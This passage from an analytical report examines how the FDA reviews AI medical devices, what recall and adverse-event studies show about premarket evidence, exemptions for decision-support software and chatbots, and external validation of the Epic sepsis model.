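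A hold that every product gets can't screen out bad products by itself, so the effect of review depends on how the company responds. The company might retrain its model, drop a claim it can't support or abandon the product. Or it might repeat the analysis with a better method, get the same answer and sell the same product some months later. The FDA's phrase covers both bad methods and bad results, so we can't tell from it how often each of these happened.

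The statistic also leaves out any products that companies abandoned after a deficiency letter, so review may have done more screening than the figure suggests. But the FDA chose the product code while defending its own role, and other codes may have lower rates.

So the holds are good evidence that review changes products or the evidence behind them, but weak evidence that it prevents harm. A product with a badly designed test may still be good, and a hospital might have caught some of the bad ones. The FDA could narrow this down by comparing each product's claims and test results at filing with those at clearance, but outsiders cannot, because the FDA does not publish the original applications. Harrison.ai has asked that the FDA record how often companies remove findings or narrow their claims in response to reviewers, because it believes this deprives patients of useful tools. The same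 record would help show how often review removes false claims.

### How much of the evidence comes from patients?

Studies of the evidence behind AI devices reach very different results, mostly because they count different things. Lunde and co-authors linked 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials and three to patient outcomes. They counted an outcome only if it was the trial's main measure and directly concerned survival, serious illness, quality of life or something similar, which excluded accuracy.

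Other researchers have counted any study that a company reported. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices that the FDA had listed by 2023. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,016. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* was a smaller review of one specialty. The table is ordered from the loosest definition to the strictest.

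| What counted | Source | Share of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Any clinical testing, including on stored patient data | Orthopaedic review | 77% |
| Some details of a study | Lin and colleagues | 53% |
| A reference to prospective validation | Loganathan and colleagues | Under 20% |
| Data collected prospectively, at least in part | Lin and colleagues | 8% |
| A link to a registered trial | Lunde | 2.5% |
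| A randomized trial | Lin and colleagues | 0.9% |
| A patient outcome as the main measure | Lunde | 0.2% |

"Prospective" means that the researchers planned the study before collecting the data. For example, the Annalise infarct software's test on 2,027 scans from real patients would count towards the first two rows but none of the others, because the scans already existed.

The search by Lunde and co-authors probably missed many trials. They found trials by following links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, some of which they could not open in full. A company writes its summary before clearance, so a trial that a hospital starts two years later will not be in it. A separate search of the medical literature, using product names and words such as "mortality", could find some of those trials but would miss many others. The researchers did not systematically look for unregistered studies, and they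 had no access to studies that companies did not release. The search also overcounted, because four of the 34 trials turned out to be retrospective.

The search found trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices. Of the 34 trials it found in total, 28 measured accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. A reviewer deciding on a typical AI device therefore knows roughly how often the software is right on stored scans, but very little about what happens to patients when doctors use it.

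How much this matters depends on the device. For triage software that can only move a scan up the list, a good accuracy test on varied scans may be enough to decide whether it can be sold, and a trial might take so long that the company replaces the tested version before it ends. The case for a trial is stronger when doctors are likely to act directly on the output. Lunde and co-authors did not compare AI devices with other devices, so it is also unclear whether AI devices are unusual in this respect.

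### Predicates without AI

A 510(k) comparison is only as informative as the predicate. Cleared devices serve as predicates for later ones, which can create long chains, and some of these lead back to devices without AI. A 2023 study cited by Loganathan and colleagues found that as many as a third of the predicates for AI devices did not use AI.

For example, suppose a doctor measures the heart on an ultrasound machine by placing markers on the picture by hand. The manufacturer adds software that places the markers automatically and names the old machine as its predicate. Both have the same intended use, and the company can test whether the software's measurements agree with the doctor's. But the software may make errors because it learned quirks of its training images. The old machine had no such training, so its record doesn't show how often these errors occur or how anyone would notice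 them.

In a long chain, small losses in accuracy can also add up if each new product may be slightly less accurate than its predicate. If the original caught 90% of bleeds and each successor lost two percentage points, the fifth would catch 80%, a drop no reviewer would have accepted in a single step.

Special controls limit both problems for triage software because they require performance tests regardless of the predicate. There also seems to be an informal minimum. In its summary, Harrison.ai refers to a "typical, but not prescriptive" standard of 80% on both measures of accuracy for triage devices (Innolitics). Review of device types without such controls depends more on the predicate. For 23% of orthopedic AI devices, manufacturers reported no clinical testing and relied on technical or clinical similarity to the predicate, according to the orthopedic review.

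### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In its refusal, the FDA suggested that manufacturers could use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to get some of what the petition asked for. For instance, the maker of the head-scan software might plan to retrain its model as it obtains scans from new types of scanner. Its PCCP would describe the retraining, specify a fixed set of test scans and commit the company to releasing a new version only if it still caught at least 90% of bleeds without raising more false alarms. Once the FDA had authorized the plan, the company could, without filing again, release each version that passed. It would need a new application to add skull fracture detection if the plan did not mention fractures.

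One example is DESKi's HeartFocus, which guides users in taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorized its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as part of a Traditional 510(k). DESKi still filed a Special 510(k) for a later version, presumably because some of the changes fell outside the plan. The FDA cleared that version in June 2026 (Innolitics).

In that quarter, 12 of the 86 AI authorizations (14%) referred to a PCCP, compared with about 10% of the AI devices cleared in 2025. Neither count covers the whole FDA list, but the share among older devices must be lower still because PCCPs are recent. Harrison.ai's own infarct software does not have one, according to the FDA's database.

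The company objects, correctly, that a PCCP does not lower the standard of evidence for a broad product with many findings. A PCCP speeds up repairs and improvements to a product that reviewers have already examined, whereas the petition would have let companies launch new ones. RSNA wants PCCPs to be mandatory and stronger. It points out that a fixed model can become less safe as patients and scanners change, so slowing updates also has risks. It also wants hospitals to be able to report problems directly to the FDA, because a manufacturer monitoring its own product may not see how it interacts with the other software in a radiology department.

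### Who does the reviewing?

FDA review depends on reviewers who can spot a bad test. Much of the agency's expertise in AI for medical imaging was in its Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability, which had grown to about 40 people by early 2025. Its scientists tried to "break" companies' models by testing them in a variety of clinical situations. They also explained the technology to senior regulators. A former employee said some of those regulators had "no idea" how it worked.

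In 2025 about 15 of the 40 scientists were laid off or chose to leave during the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign, according to a Reuters investigation republished as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). A second unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said the workload had nearly doubled for some reviewers, and one former reviewer said this made them more likely to miss things. A government spokesperson replied that the FDA applied the same rigorous standards as before and was still recruiting people with AI expertise. Reuters did not report how many of the lost scientists the agency had replaced.

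The cuts did not produce an obvious slowdown. The FDA authorized a record 335 AI devices in 2025, and its 86 authorizations in the second quarter of 2026 were only slightly below the 91 of a year earlier (Innolitics). The remaining staff may have worked harder or asked fewer questions, and the number of authorizations doesn't show which. The number of major deficiencies per application before and after the cuts would be more informative, and the FDA must have those figures because it writes the deficiency letters.

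## What has gone wrong with AI devices after authorization, and did weak evidence predict it?

Nobody keeps a count of patients harmed by AI devices, so researchers who want to know whether better evidence before sale means fewer problems afterwards have mostly used recalls as a stand-in. Two groups have compared how often companies recall AI devices that reached the market with and without a reported clinical study. One group found that devices without a study were recalled much more often, while the other found a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

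### Two studies of nearly the same devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 950 AI devices in the FDA's recall database in November 2024. From the FDA's summaries, they sorted the devices into those with no reported validation, those tested on existing data and those tested in a prospective trial. Companies had recalled 60 of the 950 (6.3%). The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Because recalls are uncommon, the risk of recall was also close to three times as high.

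*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorization until their first recall or the end of August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them (4.8%).

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

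These raw figures agree well with Lee and colleagues, since devices without a reported study again had about three times the risk. The difference appears once Ren and colleagues adjust for other characteristics. In their model, the probability that a company has recalled a device by time *t* is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^α × e^η)

where λ and α describe how the risk builds up over time, and η adds together the effects of the device's characteristics. There were more than 30 characteristics and only 43 recalls, so Ren and colleagues used a method that shrinks weakly supported effects towards zero.

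After adjustment, devices with missing study information had a hazard ratio of 1.39, so at any given age their risk of recall was 39% higher than that of devices with a reported study. The 95% interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no effect. For devices with no study, the model's predictions imply a ratio of about 1.3, since a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one. Ren and colleagues still describe missing information as a risk factor because they accepted any effect whose direction had at least an 80% probability of being right, which is a low bar for a model with so many characteristics.

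Hardware is one likely reason for the smaller estimate. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but 2.1% of standalone software. Even after adjustment, the combined products had 4.45 times the hazard of recall (1.92 to 10.66). Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a product included hardware. If companies report clinical studies less often for scanners with built-in AI than for standalone diagnostic software, some of the recalls that Lee and colleagues link to weak evidence may have happened because scanners have more parts that can break.

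But Ren and colleagues probably adjusted for too much. Their model also adjusts for injury and malfunction reports about each device, and for safety notices that its manufacturer issued in Europe. Suppose a company tests its product badly and misses a fault, users report the fault, and the company recalls the product. Comparing devices with similar reports would hide much of the effect of the bad testing. The European notices are an even bigger problem. Manufacturers issue them when they correct a product, so a notice in Germany and a recall in the United States may be the same event.

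The later study weakens the earlier one without refuting it, because its interval includes both no effect and a ratio of 2.8. A device without a reported study probably has a somewhat higher risk of recall, but it's unclear how much of that risk a study would remove. The agreement in the raw figures adds little confidence, because both studies used the FDA's list and must share most of their devices. *PROACTIVE-AI*, a model that predicts recalls, also adds little confidence. Its strongest predictor was the number of patients in a device's clinical trials, but its developers built it on Lee and colleagues' data.

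There is also little sign that prospective trials help more than tests on existing data. Among recalled devices, those with a prospective trial averaged 2.0 recalls each and those tested on existing data averaged 1.9, compared with 3.4 for those with no reported validation. The groups are small, and the averages exclude every device that was never recalled. Companies also often gave little detail about their studies. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the source of Ren and colleagues' device data, found a reported clinical study for 13 of the 43 recalled devices, and only four of those came with details of the design.

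Companies recalled 30 of the 398 devices that had no reported study or missing information. If a study of each device would have lowered the recall risk to 2.6%, companies would have recalled about 10. By this rough calculation, avoiding one recalled device would have taken about 20 extra studies. It would have taken about 50 if we use Ren and colleagues' adjusted ratios instead.

Regulators' choices could also distort the comparison. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covered 28,556 devices of all kinds that the FDA had cleared or approved. The hazard of recall was 2.7 times as high for devices with premarket approval as for those with 510(k) clearance, presumably because the devices with premarket approval were riskier to begin with. If the FDA also asks for more evidence about riskier AI devices within the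 510(k) route, both studies could underestimate the benefit of good evidence.

### Do companies recall AI devices unusually often?

Lee and colleagues found that 79 of 182 recall events for AI devices (43%) came within 12 months of clearance, a share they called approximately double that for all 510(k) devices. The Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News misread this and reported that AI devices had about twice the recall rate of all devices authorized under similar rules, which the study did not find.

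Companies seem to recall AI devices about as often as 510(k) devices overall. Dubin and colleagues estimated that companies recall 12.6% of 510(k) devices within nine years, which would be about 7% within five years if the risk were steady. For AI devices, the five-year figure is 8.2%. Most AI devices are in radiology, where recalls are more common anyway. In the same study, companies had recalled 16.1% of radiology devices after two to 12 years on the market, the highest share of any large specialty.

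Even the 43% figure is hard to interpret, because it depends on how old the devices are. Suppose that 200 devices have been on sale for one year and 100 for five years, and that each has a 2% chance of recall every year, whatever its age. We would expect six recalls in the devices' first year (four among the new devices and two among the old ones) and eight in later years. So 43% of recalls would come in the first year, although new devices are no riskier than old ones. The devices that Dubin and colleagues studied had all been on the market for at least two years, while many of the AI devices were newer, so a larger share of the AI devices' recalls would come early even if the risk did not change with age.

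Survival figures avoid this problem because at each age they count only the devices that have reached that age. Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% of AI devices went without a recall for one year, 93.5% for three years and 91.8% for five. The yearly risk of a first recall can be calculated from these figures.

| Time since clearance | Recall-free at start | Recall-free at end | Risk per year |
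|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100% | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Years 2 and 3 | 96.6% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 0.9% |

(For the two-year periods, the yearly risk is one minus the square root of the end figure divided by the start figure.)

The first year seems to be the riskiest, with about twice the yearly risk of the next two. We would expect this if clearance lets through faults that users soon notice. But the later figures rest on fewer and older devices, and Ren and colleagues' model implies a roughly constant risk. For a typical device with a reported study, the model's predicted cumulative risk grows almost in proportion to time, from 0.31% after 30 days to 3.69% after a year, and the model uses a single curve for devices of all ages.

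Both could be right. If a small group of fault-prone products is recalled early, the average risk among the rest will fall even if no product becomes safer with age. In that case, a regulator would do better to identify that group before sale than to watch every product closely for a year.

### What a recall measures

Lin and colleagues reviewed 691 AI devices and found 113 recalls of 40 devices after clearance. A recall may be only a minor correction, and it does not necessarily mean that the AI was wrong or that anyone was in danger. The reasons for these recalls included a battery that ran down too quickly, an ultrasound probe with a handle that could crack, and lubricating grease that left marks on images of the head.

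Software problems accounted for 85 of the 113 recalls, but few of these clearly involved a prediction by an AI model. One product could show another patient's scans when a doctor compared images. Others flipped images, failed to start promptly or recorded the same blood glucose reading twice. The closest case to the invented head-scan software that misses bleeds is a product recalled once for low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment. A single product, apparently software for planning radiotherapy, had 27 recalls, almost a quarter of the total.

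Hardware recalls are common partly because of what the FDA counts as an AI device. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, 399 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list (24.7%) are scanners and other imaging systems. The AI in these products typically performs tasks such as reducing noise or positioning the patient, and does not produce a separate diagnosis. If one of these CT scanners is recalled because its table jams, that counts as a recall of an AI device.

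Lee and colleagues classed 109 of the 182 recall events as diagnostic or measurement errors. This doesn't show that AI errors are the main problem, because such a category can include errors unrelated to AI. For example, Lin and colleagues list one recall for false positives caused by badly made chemical probes and another for false negatives caused by weak reagents.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. After adjustment, their devices had 5.9 times the odds of recall (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to launch products too early. Faults in their products may also be more likely to be found, because these companies make many of the big scanners and sell to more hospitals. A fault that affects one scan in 100,000 will be found sooner in a product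 used by thousands of hospitals than in a startup's product used by three, where it may never be found.

Careful companies may also have more recalls, because the manufacturer usually starts the recall. Suppose two companies sell head-scan software with the same fault. One collects results from its customers, finds the fault and sends out a patch, which the FDA records as a recall. The other never checks for faults, so it has no recall and its product appears safer on the measure that both studies use.

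The FDA grades recalls by how much harm the fault could do, from class I (the most serious) to class III. Dubin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 575 of 3,565 radiology devices with 510(k) clearance, but only six of those devices had a class I recall. Neither study of AI devices accounted for these grades when relating recalls to evidence, so a recall to fix a slow startup counted as much as one for a fault that could kill.

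Recall grades can also mislead. Dubin and colleagues point out that the class II recall of a metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR, had far more impact on public health than the class I recall of a surgical stapler. They also mention Essure, a sterilization implant that its manufacturer took off the market without a formal recall.

### AI in sinus surgery

The best-known case of alleged harm shows how little can be established from public records. The case involves the TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use during ear, nose and throat operations to see where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system. According to a company post, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

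In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received eight reports about the device, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters found that the FDA received at least 100 from then until November 2025, at least 10 of them involving injured patients. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain through the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

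Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, roughly nine times as many. But no public source gives the number of operations in either period, so the rate of reports per operation can't be calculated. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate didn't change. That would be a large increase in use, though it is conceivable for a young product with heavy marketing. Publicity can also prompt people to report, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

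Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had surgery in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. The same surgeon, who had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both. Fernihough's suit alleges that the company set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology so it could launch sooner. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any of the injuries. Integra is right that the FDA reports show only that someone used the device in an operation that went wrong.

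The courts have not settled the question either. In June 2024, the Texas Court of Appeals directed a trial court to withdraw an order it had granted to Ralph, but did not rule on what caused the stroke (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). Both suits were still going on when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026), created the following month, records Ralph's allegations and the companies' denials but no verdict.

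There was also a recall of 141 units in September 2023. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) reports that one version of the software displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. This could lead to leaking brain fluid, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed a new version of the software.

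The fault sounds like the ones in the injury reports, but it doesn't confirm the lawsuits' claims. The FDA's recall record doesn't mention AI, and the recall concerned a curette, whereas both patients had operations in which the surgeon inflates a balloon in the sinus. The AI also plans a path rather than tracking an instrument, although adding it could have introduced an error elsewhere in the software.

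The FDA gave the cause of the recall as "Software Design Change". Even an excellent trial of the original product cannot detect a fault that the company introduces in a later update. Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of the ways AI can injure patients, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Updates therefore limit how well evidence at clearance can predict recalls, and make it more important to test later changes.

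### Why the reports rarely reveal a wrong prediction

The FDA collects adverse event reports in a public database called MAUDE. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 (about 8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, attributed 75% of recalls to software. The two counts cover different devices and years, but part of the gap is probably because users report what they saw go wrong and don't know the cause.

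Companies often dispute reports that blame the AI. In June 2025 someone reported that Sonio Detect, which analyzes fetal ultrasound scans, was mislabeling body parts. Samsung Medison, whose subsidiary makes it, replied that the report did not indicate any safety issue. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It said some of the others were problems with how data were displayed.

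*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but their breakdown contradicts this, because even the four most-reported product types add up to only 82%.

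The reports may be concentrated in these two products because their manufacturers are diligent about reporting, so the concentration doesn't show that the products are bad. The database contains little about other devices. The product code for triage software, which would include the head-scan software, had two reports in the whole period.

The reports also lack detail. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Each of these gaps was larger than in reports about other devices. The classifications can also be wrong. Two reports involving users of the glucose meter were classified as deaths, but neither account suggested that the meter was to blame. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human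 analyst.

Even complete and accurate reports would miss most wrong predictions. Companies have to report a malfunction only if a recurrence could cause or contribute to death or serious injury, and a wrong prediction may not be a malfunction at all. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, it may have worked perfectly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. The error appears only across a group of patients, as in Babic and colleagues' example of software that assigns an 80% risk to each of 100 patients when only 30 of them are ill.

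A gradual loss of accuracy is just as hard to see. Suppose the head-scan software catches 90% of bleeds when the hospital installs it, and a new scanner then reduces this to 80%. If 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, the software now misses four per 1,000 scans instead of two. Each miss looks like those covered by the warnings in the manual, so no individual doctor has any reason to file a report. The hospital would need about 85 confirmed bleeds, or more than 4,000 scans, to distinguish the change from bad luck by the usual statistical standards. Someone would also have to compare the software's alerts with the radiologists' findings on all of those scans.

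Babic and colleagues point out that MAUDE has no way to record a change in a hospital's patients, or in the link between what the software measures and the disease. It also doesn't capture software that doctors find useless and ignore.

Lin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 14 of the 36 AI devices with adverse event reports (39%), but only 4% of the rest. This may be because reports help companies find faults, or because widely used devices have more reports and more recalls. But of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no European safety notice.

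### Checking devices in use

In draft guidance from 2025, described in *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA recommended that manufacturers have a plan to monitor how their AI devices perform after sale. A good plan could detect the fall from 90% to 80% in the head-scan example, but only if the company can get radiologists' findings from its customers. The draft does not set up a national system to collect the results.

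Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every quarter any significant updates to the training data or substantial changes in the conditions of use. Manufacturers would also check whether the software gives similar patients similar results and works equally well for different groups. Babic and colleagues also want independent investigators to examine deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report, which would reduce false attributions but could delay important reports.

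Of these ideas, regular performance figures would help most, if they included how many patients the software was used on. With that number, researchers could have calculated TruDi's injury rate before and after the AI was added. Quarterly reports would still depend on what companies choose to look for. A registry that collects results directly from hospitals, like the one the American College of Radiology runs, would depend less on companies' choices.

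Ren and colleagues suggest combining American and European safety data. In their study, devices with a European safety notice but no MAUDE report had 4.28 times the hazard of recall in the United States (interval 1.01 to 13.10). Some of those notices may have described the same correction as the recall, and so would not have given the FDA an early warning. But matching the two sets of records takes little effort and would have flagged 25 devices that MAUDE did not.

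Lee and colleagues go further and suggest time-limited clearances, which would lapse unless the company produced confirming data. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if a device had no public clinical data, no validation after sale and no proof that it works in practice.

A time limit need not delay hospitals' use of a system. In the invented example of 100 systems, waiting for the six-month check deprived patients of 432 units of benefit from the safe systems that passed. With a time limit, hospitals could use those systems while the companies collected evidence, but they would also use the unsafe ones. A time limit therefore suits software that can do little harm before the deadline better than software that could injure someone on its first day.

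A five-year limit is probably too long. By Lee and colleagues' own figures, about four-fifths of the devices recalled within five years are first recalled within three. The limit could still catch products that fail unnoticed, but many of those would be nearly obsolete by then. A company that had released a new version might also argue that its five years had restarted.

A shorter limit would put more pressure on small companies. Many of them have only one authorized device, and some would withdraw a safe product because they couldn't afford to study it. The FDA could prevent some of these withdrawals by accepting results from routine use, such as studies that compare the software's alerts with radiologists' findings at several hospitals. For the head-scan software, a few thousand scans at each hospital would be enough to detect a serious loss of accuracy, and a busy hospital could collect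 them within a year.

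## What happens with medical AI that needs no authorization?

Recall and injury records cover only products that the FDA treats as medical devices. Hospitals also use AI that companies don't have to submit to the agency. Its makers generally don't have to report injuries. Much of what outsiders know about its safety therefore comes from hospitals that tested it themselves.

A company first judges for itself whether its product is exempt. It can ask the FDA for an opinion, but it doesn't have to.

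### Where the line runs

The 21st Century Cures Act exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions only if it meets four conditions. The fullest account of them is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. In simplified form, the conditions are:

1. The software does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns of repeated measurements such as a heart tracing.
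2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and leaves the decision to that person.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Under the first two conditions, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous monitor are a pattern, so software that analyzes them is a device.

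The fourth condition also excludes most software for urgent decisions, even if it explains its suggestions well. The FDA reasons that people in a hurry tend to follow a computer's suggestion (automation bias) because they have no time to consider anything else.

The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease, or a single recommendation instead of a list. The agency defended this strict reading as late as January 2025, when it denied a petition on the subject, according to the National Law Review. A year later it issued the new version without asking for public comment. The FDA still says that software giving a single recommendation fails the third condition. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software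 meets the other conditions, a policy that covers many risk scores.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that this approach lets the FDA withdraw its leniency whenever it chooses. They advise device companies and welcome much of the change, but ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated could harm patients.

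The guidance includes pairs of products that differ in one respect.

| FDA does not enforce the rules | FDA regulates as a device | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart and circulation problems | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Picks a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Picks a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Summarizes a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also finds the abnormalities in the image | Image analysis |
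| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also diagnoses the infection from spectroscopy data | Signal analysis |

The two products in the first row could use the same four inputs (weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test) and perhaps the same model. The company can start selling if it claims to predict the next ten years, but has to apply to the FDA if it claims to predict the next 24 hours. At a March 2026 town hall, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained that a doctor using the second product would not have time to consider the basis for its prediction, though not every 24-hour prediction would need review for this reason. As Gonzalez and Newberger note, it's unclear how far ahead a product must predict to avoid review, so a company that predicts risk over the next week has to guess whether it needs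 to apply.

The rule reasonably demands more of software for urgent decisions, which can do harm before anyone notices a mistake. But the harm also depends on how often the software is wrong and how many patients it affects, and the exemption limits neither. A score that underestimates ten-year risk could leave thousands of people without a drug they need. The FDA recommends that the company describe its validation studies to doctors, but no reviewer checks those studies before the software is sold. The main safeguard is the health secretary's power to bring a type of exempt software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

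### Note-taking tools and chatbots

AI note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, listen to a medical visit and draft the doctor's note. They usually fall outside FDA regulation because the law excludes software for keeping patient records, and a tool that only writes down what people said makes no recommendation.

A tool that also suggests a diagnosis has to meet the four conditions. FDA officials said at the town hall that a tool built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, may qualify if it sufficiently enables the clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. This is harder to establish for a language model than for software that looks up a guideline. A language model can write a convincing explanation, with references, for an answer it reached in some other way, so a doctor who checks the explanation may not be checking what produced the answer.

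General-purpose chatbots escape review because a product is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA does not regulate a technology as a device merely because it includes AI. A company that sells a chatbot for everything from recipes to tax questions can say that it has no medical purpose. If another company sold the same model as an app for diagnosing chest pain, the app would be a device, even if both products gave identical answers to the same question. The exemption for recommendations to professionals does not cover chatbots when they advise patients.

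"Wellness" is another label that can exempt a product from FDA authorization. In 2024 Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personalized wellness recommendations, and said that this did not require a submission to the FDA (MedTech Dive). In January 2026 the FDA also widened the wellness category. It had earlier sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter about a feature that estimated blood pressure. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, wearables may now estimate blood pressure without review if the company makes no disease claims and meets some other conditions.

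### The Epic sepsis model

The best-studied case of AI that spread without FDA review is a warning system for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis kills about 270,000 people a year in the United States. Early treatment improves survival, but the first signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses.

Epic Systems sells electronic health record (EHR) software that, according to its chief executive, holds the records of 54% of US patients. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes from data already in the record. Within three years, hundreds of hospitals were using it.

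Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, then tested it on their own patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The researchers excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened, because a warning at that point adds no new information.

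The Michigan researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. With an alert threshold in Epic's recommended range, the software raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

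The gap came largely from how Epic defined sepsis. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that the company identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician responded, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The software was therefore trained to predict which cases doctors would recognize as sepsis and when they would do so.

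Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also said the software would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

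The point about the threshold is fair for the number of alerts, but it can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. The 183 patients are about 7% of the sepsis cases, the same share that the researchers said the software caught and clinicians missed, so the two sides were describing the same result. To find those patients, the software would have flagged roughly 6,900 hospitalizations, or about 38 for each patient.

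Later research supported the critics. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second study, in which the software could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the software's accuracy was 87% over the whole hospital stay but 53% before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, and that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023. TechTarget reports that a review of 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools found a mean AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Results varied widely between hospitals, and in a few tests the model did worse than chance.

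Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis and lets each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the old one.

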